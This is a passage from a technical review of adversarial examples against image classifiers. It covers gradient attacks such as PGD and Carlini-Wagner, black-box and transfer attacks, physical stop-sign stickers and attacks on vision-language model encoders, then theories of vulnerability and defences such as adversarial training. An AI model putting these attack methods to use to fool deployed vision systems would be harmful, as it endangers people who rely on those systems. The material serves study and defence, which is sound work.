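The same kind of deep network misread fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is ink or blank paper. Much smaller changes caused errors on larger photographs. In the best-known example, a change of about one brightness level per pixel made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

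### Several small steps

A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can fail to cause an error that several small steps would cause. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore recalculated the gradient after every step. When they limited the change in each pixel to 16 brightness levels out of 255, they took 20 steps of one level each and moved any pixel that exceeded the limit back to it.

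"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared altering an image in one step with altering it in repeated small steps, using 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. A single step halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limit on how much each pixel could change, but raising the limit to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale hardly lowered accuracy further. Above that, the single step mostly degraded the picture, until people couldn't recognise it either. Repeated steps fooled the network more often while leaving the picture intact.

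Many of these errors were uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues also targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produced mistakes such as calling a dog an aeroplane. With this method, the network misclassified most images even when the limit on changes to the image was fairly small.

Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the limit instead of the original image. Their version, projected gradient descent (PGD), became a standard attack. An attacker can run it from several random points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier.

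Biggio and Roli point out that attacks on PDF detectors had already used projected gradients, so deep-learning researchers were partly rediscovering the method.

A gradient-based attack could get stuck at a poor solution. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran one from 100,000 random starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at very different altered images, but with nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence supports this for the networks they tried, though it can't rule out a rare altered image with much higher loss that all the runs missed. It also doesn't apply to networks whose gradients are misleading.

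### Carlini and Wagner's optimisation

PGD takes the limit as given and looks for the worst error within it. Carlini and Wagner went back to Szegedy's question, the smallest change that produces a chosen label t, and looked for a better way to answer it. They minimise

‖δ‖² + c × f(x + δ)

where δ is the change and f measures how far the network still is from answering t:

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, 0)

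While another label has a higher score than t, f is positive and the search tries to give t the highest score. Once t has the highest score, f is zero and the search only shrinks the change. The constant c sets the balance between these two goals. Carlini and Wagner try different values of c and keep the smallest one that works. They also write each pixel as a function that stays between 0 and 1, so the search can't produce an impossible colour.

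The scores in f are the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. When a network is almost certain of its answer, a small change to the image barely changes the probabilities, so their gradient gives the search almost no guidance. In one of Carlini and Wagner's measurements, a gradient based on probabilities was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later. Raw scores change much more evenly. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst.

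They also built versions of the attack for the L∞ and L0 distances. The table compares three L∞ attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by the average change needed and how often each produced the chosen label. They tried about 100 wrong labels per photograph.

| Attack | Easiest label | Average label | Hardest label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | Never succeeded |
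| Repeated steps | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

A one-step attack works as well as the other methods if the attacker can try many wrong labels and settle for the easiest, but it is nearly useless for getting a particular label. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of about 1.5 brightness levels for a typical label. Their L0 version changed about 410 of a photograph's nearly 90,000 pixels. These attacks are often 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

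### Attacking a network without seeing inside it

In the attacks so far, the attacker has known the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether images that fool one network would fool another. They split MNIST's training images in half and trained three small networks. The table shows how often the second and third networks misclassified test digits altered to fool the first.

| Change to the digits | Different design, same half of the data | Same design, other half of the data |
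| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change that fools the first network (average 0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes transferred poorly, probably because they move an image only just past the first network's boundary, and the other networks' boundaries are in slightly different places. Larger changes in the same direction transferred much better. Carlini and Wagner's attack can produce images with these larger changes by requiring the chosen label's score to exceed every other label's by a set margin, and they recommend testing defences with such images.

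An attacker can improve the odds of fooling an unfamiliar network by crafting images that fool several others at once. Goodfellow reproduces a 2016 experiment in which researchers altered photographs to fool four networks and then showed them to a fifth. Each network, when held back as the fifth, labelled at most 6% of the images correctly. The changes averaged about 17 brightness levels, roughly ten times as much as in Szegedy's ostrich examples, so the experiment did not test invisible changes.

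In the same year, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked networks that they could only query. Like Biggio and colleagues in their attack on PDF detectors, they built adversarial examples against a substitute trained on the target's answers. Choosing the queries well makes the substitute's boundary more like the target's, so more of the adversarial examples transfer. The attacker therefore doesn't have to rely on two independently trained networks making the same mistakes.

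The method also defeats the defence of hiding a network's probabilities and returning only the label. This defence leaves the attacker with no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the label. But OpenAI explains that the network still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, and that an attacker can use the gradients of a substitute trained on the labels.

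If the target does return scores, an attacker can skip the substitute and estimate the gradient directly, by altering the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. Evans reports that an early attack of this kind, which aimed for the least likely label, took an average of about 118,000 queries per MNIST digit and 60,000 per CIFAR-10 photo. But the 20 easiest photos took fewer than 16,000 queries each on average, while the attack still failed on some images after 256,000. An attacker who needs any 20 successes can therefore concentrate on easy images. Evans found that choosing them by a simple rule took only 30% to 50% more queries than choosing them with perfect foresight.

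### Printed photos and stop signs

All these attackers can set the exact value of every pixel the network receives. A camera introduces further changes, which might wipe out the calculated pattern. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by printing altered photographs on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that the network labelled correctly after they were printed and photographed.

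Many of the adversarial images still fooled the network after they were printed and photographed, although the attack was not designed to allow for the camera. Kurakin and colleagues found that images made with a single step were the most likely to keep fooling the network, even though repeated steps can make a stronger attack when the images stay digital. A likely reason is that repeated steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

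An earlier test with printed images was fairly easy, since the camera pointed almost straight at the page. When Jiajun Lu, David Forsyth and colleagues filmed altered stop signs outdoors in 2017, the patterns had little effect, and they suspected that changes in distance and angle were the reason. In response, Anish Athalye and Ilya Sutskever searched for a single change that works across many simulated views, and produced a picture of a cat that a network misread at many sizes. Lu and colleagues accepted that few people would notice the slight blurring of the cat's fur, but found that a version that also fooled the network when rotated had obviously been tampered with. A later paper, *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), nevertheless credits Athalye and colleagues with robust attacks that worked in real-world settings.

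In the most famous case, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifier mislabelled the sign as they intended in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, the intended label was a speed limit sign.

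A few months later, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran the same images and videos through two standard object detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene before labelling it, whereas the attacked classifier received small images already cropped to the sign. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's boxes are less accurate, so the pattern's position shifts slightly each time, and the detector may also use the surroundings as evidence.

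This shows that the 84.8% shouldn't be read as a success rate against a self-driving car. It doesn't show that detectors are safe, and Lu and colleagues don't claim that it does. Nobody had designed those stickers to fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the test has the same weakness as the early one that made a nonlinear PDF detector look secure. Within two months, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported stickers designed to fool detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes an attack that leaves the sign unaltered and puts a pattern of translucent dots on the camera lens.

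*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) helps to explain the conflicting results. It repeated Kurakin's procedure with a newer phone and changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Printing destroyed the patterns from both the one-step attack and PGD, and the classifier labelled the photographed images correctly. When the attack accounted for the effects of printing and photographing, accuracy often fell to zero, but the same images worked poorly as attacks when fed to the classifier directly. Physical attacks thus seem possible but depend heavily on the set-up, and an attacker who can't test with a similar printer, camera and viewing angle has much less reason to expect success.

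### Vision-language models

Many current systems that interpret images are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. They typically contain a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into lists of numbers for the language model. They can do far more than choose one of 1,000 labels, but *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) finds that current models are still vulnerable to altered images.

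The attack in that paper targets only the encoder. The attacker uses the encoder's gradients to alter the image, which takes little computation because it avoids computing gradients through the much larger language model. The attack also suggests that a capable language model doesn't make up for an encoder that misrepresents the picture. The attacker does need the encoder's weights, which are public for open models but not for most commercial ones. The paper leaves the question of how well the altered images transfer between models to future work.

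Vision-language models also struggle with difficult images that nobody has optimised to fool them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested them on what it calls natural adversarial scenarios, in tasks including labelling images, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures. It too concludes that image encoders need to be more robust. Some of its test images would count as adversarial examples under OpenAI's definition only if someone had chosen them because models get them wrong.

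## Why small changes can flip the answer

Attackers have fooled nearly every image network researchers have tried, which suggests a common cause, but researchers disagree about what it is. A good explanation has to account for why tiny, deliberately chosen changes flip the label while much larger random ones usually don't, why the chosen changes look like noise to people, and why changes designed for one network often fool others that someone else trained separately.

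Szegedy and colleagues guessed that errors are scattered through the space of possible images in tiny pockets, much as fractions are scattered among the real numbers. A number picked at random is almost never a fraction, yet there are fractions as close as you like to every number. This would explain why random noise misses the errors, but not why training would create such pockets.

### Many small effects that add up

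Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in 2014 that small changes can flip the answer because a network responds almost linearly to them and an image has many pixels. Tiny, chosen changes to every pixel can add up to a large change in the score, as in the earlier calculation with 10,000 features. The main evidence is that their one-step attack, which treats the network as linear, works well.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that adding pixels usually increases the classifier's score as fast as it increases the attacker's effect on that score, so the attacker gains nothing. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once on images of 28 by 28 pixels and once on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers got 2.7% of test digits wrong. An attacker had to change each pixel by about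 0.16 to make either classifier misread 99% of the digits, even though the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

They also built a problem with 10,000-pixel images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so the smallest change that flips its answer is to turn the right half from black towards white, and a person would agree with the new label.

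Enlarging a digit mostly repeats information that was already there, so the score was bound to grow in step. This may not hold for other problems. Still, the objection shows that linearity and many pixels aren't enough. Something must also make the classifier sensitive to changes that people consider irrelevant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, add that less linear networks have not turned out to be more robust. Goodfellow's account still explains why a chosen change does so much more than random noise of the same size.

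### A boundary that leans towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that ordinary images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images. Training determines where the decision boundary crosses this slice but hardly constrains the angle of the crossing. If the boundary tilts far enough, it lies close to every image in the slice.

Suppose each input has two measurements. The first, x, is close to +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The second, z, is noise that rarely exceeds 0.002. A classifier that scores inputs by x labels them all correctly. So does one that scores them by x + 100z, because 100z rarely exceeds 0.2. But an attacker has to change x by about 1 to fool the first classifier, and can fool the second by changing z by just over 0.01. Testing on ordinary inputs would not reveal this difference. With thousands of measurements instead of two,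 random noise would rarely point in the direction that flips the answer.

Tanay and Griffin thought boundaries lean because of overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the training sample. They trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different penalties on large weights. With a heavy penalty, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7, and the boundary was within about 4 degrees of the one halfway between those averages. With the lightest penalty, the angle was about 83 degrees, the weights looked like noise, and the test error was above its minimum. The changes that fooled this classifier were smaller and noisier than those that fooled the heavy-penalty one, like the changes that fool deep networks on photographs.

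They therefore suggested that deep networks fail for the same reason and that the right penalty might fix them, though they didn't know what that penalty would be. Penalising weights worked only when the classifier used raw pixel values. After one standard rescaling of the pixels, a change of around 10^−18 could fool a classifier with a test error of 1.5%. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later conjectured that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, removes the lean.

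If overfitting is the cause, the patterns that fool a network should be accidents of its training set and useless for labelling new images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this after two theoretical explanations had appeared.

### Geometry in many dimensions

In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues asked whether the number of dimensions could explain why small changes flip the answer, regardless of the classifier. They studied the artificial problem of telling points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They proved that if a classifier mislabels even a small fixed share of one sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions.

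This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point is chosen as the north pole. Suppose the classifier mislabels 0.1% of the inner sphere. Packing all the errors into a round cap at the north pole keeps them as far as possible from the other points. That cap begins about 3.1/√d above the equator, which is 0.14 when the dimension d is 500. A typical point is therefore about 0.14 from an error, although the outer sphere is 0.3 away. Reducing the error rate a millionfold, to one in a billion, would less than double this distance, because the cap would then begin at 6/√d, or 0.27.

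Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved related results the same year for a broader range of problems, including images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. Their theorem assumes that no small region contains too much of any class.

Real images probably don't fit that assumption well. The half-black and half-white images don't fit it, because every image in a class has the same right half, and a robust classifier exists for them despite their 10,000 dimensions. Photographs also have a lot of structure. Such theorems cover every possible classifier, including a person, so if they applied to photographs at changes of one or two brightness levels, people would make these mistakes too. Ilyas and colleagues object that these theories can't explain the reasonably robust classifiers researchers have trained on standard datasets. The theorems may set a limit for some kinds of data, but ordinary networks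 fail at much smaller changes than people do.

### Too few examples

Also in 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proposed that training sets are large enough for accuracy but not for robustness. In the theoretical model that Ilyas and colleagues summarise, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with √d, where d is the dimension of the input.

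Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. One feature is nearly useless for telling the classes apart, but all of them together are decisive. A learner that has seen a single example of the +1 class can use its feature values as weights. New examples of that class then score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so a negative score is very rare.

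The ideal weights would all be 1. The learner's weights are mostly noise and have an average size of about 4. An attacker can shift every feature by 0.3, which is tiny compared with its ordinary variation, and lower the score by 0.3 × 4 × 10,000 = 12,000, enough to flip the label. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise shrinks and the average size of the weights falls to about 1, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 3,000.

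This model does not easily explain why attacks transfer between classifiers. Two learners trained on one example each would have different noise in their weights, and an attack designed for the first would lower the second's score by only about 500. Ilyas and colleagues make a related objection. They had found that altered photographs could serve as training examples for the opposite class, but in Schmidt's model altered inputs could do so only if the changes were so large that no robust classifier existed.

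### A training set with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues argue that classifiers are fragile because they use real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to average zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed change δ:

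useful: average of y · f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of the smallest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

In the example with two measurements, suppose z is always close to +0.002 in one class and −0.002 in the other, rather than being noise. The sign of z then predicts the label perfectly, but an attacker can flip it by changing z by just over 0.002. Training that rewards only accuracy does nothing to discourage the classifier from relying on z.

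To find out whether such features exist in photographs, they ran the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose photos fall into ten classes.
2. For each training photo, say of a dog, they picked a target label, say "cat".
3. They altered the photo with PGD so that the network would label it "cat". The Euclidean change was at most 0.5, or about two brightness levels per colour value.
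4. They stored the altered photo with the label "cat". To a person it was plainly a mislabelled dog.
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photos alone and tested it on normal photos with their correct labels.

In one version they chose the target labels at random. In the other, every class got the label of the next class on the list, so all the dogs, for example, had the same wrong label. They repeated both versions on ImageNet photographs sorted into nine groups of animals.

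| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photos | Accuracy on normal ImageNet animals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photos and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photos, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photos, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%, despite being lower, because in that version the visible cues were consistently misleading. A network that had learned what dogs look like from those photos would have given every test dog the wrong label. To get 43.7% right, the trained network must have learned from the tiny changes, and the patterns it learned must also occur in normal photos. This contradicts the idea that the fooling patterns are merely accidents of the first network's training sample.

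In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the training photos. To rebuild each photo, they started with an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt photos labelled 85.4% of normal test photos correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could make changes of up to 0.25. Training on the original photos gave 4.5% accuracy under the same attack, and training on photos rebuilt using an ordinary network gave 0.8%. The training data therefore affects robustness even when the training method stays the same.

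The explanation also covers why attacks made for one network can fool another, since separate networks trained on similar photos would learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with the next class's labels. The designs that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

### Bugs, features or artefacts

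The online journal Distill published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the altered photos might contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features of the target class. In the version with random labels, these traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. This weakens the evidence from that version, but not from the other, in which robust features mostly pointed to the wrong class.

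In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh points out that a feature can count as useful but fragile merely because it combines a robust cue with something meaningless that an attacker can change. Ilyas and colleagues accept this gap in their definitions, but reply that a network trained on such combinations would not have done well on normal photos.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit predictive features. These examples didn't transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them didn't learn to classify normal photos. So there are at least two kinds of adversarial example. This limits the original claim, though Ilyas and colleagues never said that fragile features were the only cause. It also supports their view that transfer depends on shared features.

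In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner accepts that these features are predictive and not just the result of overfitting. He suggests that people may miss them because our eyesight is less acute or because we can't grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. But some of them may be artefacts, patterns that come from recording or processing the data. Lens flare, for instance, is a regular pattern in photographs that comes from the camera, not the scene. An artefact can be a reliable guide as long as the conditions that produce it last.

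Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that the patterns go with the label "cat" in CIFAR-10, but it can't settle whether they are features of cats themselves. The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos, so an artefact of how people assembled the collection would have predicted labels in both.

### Features that share neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause inside the network. Both work at Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally. A network may need to keep track of far more features than it has neurons. It can manage this if few of them are present in any one image, by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activity and letting the directions overlap a little. This arrangement is called superposition, and its cost is interference:

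reading for feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), over all other features i

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is and vᵢ is its direction. Ordinary images activate few features, so the sum stays small and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up, as in Goodfellow's argument about pixels. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although each feature adds only 0.01.

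Nelson Elhage and colleagues had observed the effect in 2022 in toy networks that squeeze many features through a few neurons and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis used 100 features and 20 neurons. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack, except for a dip where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing.

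Nobody could control superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis compared ImageNet networks with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a network's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition because they could think of no other explanation. This is much weaker evidence than the toy experiments, since adversarial training may simplify a network's activity in other ways.

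Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, using an artificial task in which networks had to pass evidence about many classes through fewer neurons. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps between features, and the attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. Attacks transferred 5% of the time between networks that had arranged their features differently, and 98% when the data forced them into nearly the same arrangement. With as many neurons as classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

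The results for image classifiers were less clear. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed the ten CIFAR-10 classes through two neurons, the overlaps predicted well which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, which gave the classes more room, the correlation fell to 0.16. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that robustness nevertheless stayed low and roughly flat throughout. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

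Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not reduce superposition everywhere, though it should if superposition were the main cause. They estimated the number of features in a network from how evenly its activity was spread over the output of a sparse autoencoder. Adversarial training as much as doubled the count in tasks with two classes, but lowered it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. The estimate depends heavily on the autoencoder, so it is better for comparing networks than for counting features, but the same is true of Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ImageNet.

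Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones, so the network had fewer features to pack in. The set-up nearly guaranteed this result, because the attacker's budget was 10% of the average input size, or about 1, while a weak feature could never exceed 0.2, which is too small for any network to protect.

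### Which explanations fit together

Several of these accounts explain different things. Linearity explains how a large effect builds up from many small ones, but not why the classifier is sensitive to them. Fragile features, noisy weights and superposition are possible sources of that sensitivity, and a network could have all three. Ilyas and colleagues see Schmidt's result as following naturally from their own, because a network that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each example and so needs more of them.

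Tanay and Griffin's geometry is also compatible with fragile features. A boundary may lean in a direction in which images hardly vary because that direction really helps to predict the label. They allowed for this in linear classifiers but attributed the failures of deep networks to overfitting. The experiment with wrong labels counts against the overfitting explanation.

Researchers still disagree about whether the weakness lies mainly in the data or in how the network stores it. Gorton and Lewis reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels, suggesting that the altered photos contain interfering combinations of good features, from which a new network can learn. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Ordinary training on the rebuilt photos produced a fairly robust network, which supports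 the data explanation. The artificial task shows that storage alone can cause the weakness, since every input was genuine evidence for its class and there were no fragile cues to learn.

The explanations also imply different things about scale. The table shows what would follow if each were the main cause and engineers kept training in the usual way.

| Main cause | Larger networks | More data of the same kind |
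| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearity | No help if they still respond linearly to small changes | No help |
| Overfitting | Worse, unless something restrains them | Helps |
| High-dimensional geometry | Help only by reducing ordinary errors, and then slowly | The same |
| Too few examples | Little effect | Helps, and eventually cures the problem |
| Fragile but predictive features | No help, and they may find more such features | No help |
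| Superposition | Help if the number of features stays the same | May hurt if the network then stores more features |

The image encoders in current vision-language models have learned from far more pictures than the networks of 2013, but attackers can still fool them with small changes. This weakens the overfitting explanation, and also the data-shortage explanation unless the amount of data needed is very large. If fragile features are a main cause, more of the same training won't help, and engineers will have to change the training objective so that it rewards the use of a feature only if that feature still predicts the correct label under attack.

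## Adversarial training and the defences that failed

In adversarial training, engineers change the objective by attacking the classifier throughout training and teaching it the right answers for the altered inputs. The classifier then gains little from relying on a feature that an attacker can easily reverse. In the 2010s, researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, but most of those that looked strong in their inventors' tests failed when other people tested them.

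### Training on the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each example's loss with the largest loss that an attacker could cause by changing it:

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the largest loss(θ, x′, y) for any x′ in Φ(x) ]

Here Φ(x) is the perturbation set. The part in brackets is an attack on a fixed classifier, and the minimisation around it is training. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

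In the five-word spam filter, a spam message with "free" and "winner" scores 2.5, so its hinge loss is zero and ordinary training does not change the weights in response to it. If the sender can add two words, the worst choice for the filter is "meeting" and "agenda", which lowers the score to 0.3 and raises the loss to 0.7. An adversarial training step of size 0.1 on this altered message raises the weights of all four words, and the constant, by 0.1. The altered message then scores 0.8, with a loss of 0.2.

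The step also makes the filter block some legitimate messages. A colleague's message containing "free" and "meeting" used to score −0.2 and get through. It now scores 2.1 − 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the filter blocks it.

For a deep network, nobody can find the worst change exactly. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, the attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. On the small colour photos of CIFAR-10, one training step went as follows:

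1. Take a batch of photos and shift each colour value by a random amount, up to 8 levels out of 255.
2. Move each value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has gone past the limit. Do this seven times.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss on the altered photos with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The next step computes new attacks against the updated network. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst change gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximately worst change, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

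Each step of the attack needs its own gradient, so adversarial training takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the compute for a training step with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary training step.

The 2017 results were far better than anything an undefended network could manage:

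| Test | MNIST digits, changes up to 0.3 | CIFAR-10 photos, changes up to 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| One-step attack | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starting points) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network labelled 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photos correctly. Accuracy under attack fell each time the researchers made the attack longer, so accuracy measured against any one attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

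Training against the fast one-step attack didn't work for changes of this size. The network learned to handle the narrow range of images that the attack produces, and PGD still defeated it. Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training would have made them accurate. The researchers concluded that secure networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack theirs.

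### Defensive distillation

A cheaper idea had already attracted attention. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method that needs no attacks during training. It depends on how a network turns its raw scores z into probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all labels j)

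T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Engineers train one network at a high temperature, say 20, then train a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They set the temperature back to 1 before using the second network.

On one network, defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to a 10^30-fold reduction in the gradients that attackers use. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

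The gradient vanishes because a network needs raw scores about 20 times as large as usual to give confident answers at a temperature of 20, and the scores stay that large when the temperature returns to 1. With two labels, the probability p of the leading label changes with its lead in raw score at a rate of p(1 − p). A lead of 5 gives a rate of about 0.007. A lead 20 times as large, 100, gives about 4 × 10^−44, which a computer will usually round to zero, so an attack that uses the gradient of the probabilities has no direction to follow.

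But the network's answer is the label with the highest score, and dividing every score by 20 doesn't change which label that is. Every error remains as close to its original image as before. An attacker who divides the scores gets the gradient back.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) reduced the scores in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, in the same month as the favourable report. With this and two other minor changes, a standard attack produced the label they wanted for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their own attack, which uses raw scores throughout, then succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), a follow-up to the original proposal, accepts that attackers can evade the defence and offers a variant.

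Researchers call this gradient masking. It had happened by accident in the 2013 tests of PDF detectors, where neural networks looked robust because their scores were nearly flat.

### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that gradient masking was common. They examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers reported robustness to attackers with full knowledge, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

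The seven defences hid their gradients in different ways. Thermometer encoding replaced each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually altered none of the digits, so the gradient was zero. Another defence resized and padded each image at random, so the gradient differed on every run. PixelDefend used a second network to make each image slightly more typical, and this calculation was so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing before reaching the pixels.

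These defences did not remove the errors. When a step had no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get its answer but used a smooth approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many runs.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack in the original paper | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
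| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% | 47%, so no improvement on the original attack |

In the second row, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training was weak and the network learned to resist only that attack.

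The original tests of thermometer encoding already showed a sign of a hidden gradient. Images made to fool a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the attack with full knowledge left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge can use those same images, so the 80% figure was too high. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a hidden gradient. One-step attacks may do better than attacks with repeated steps, random guessing may find errors that the gradient attack missed, or an attack with no limit on the change may still fail on some images.

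### Why a defence has to face adaptive attacks

An attack tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed changes, so it can fail either because no successful change exists or because the search missed one.

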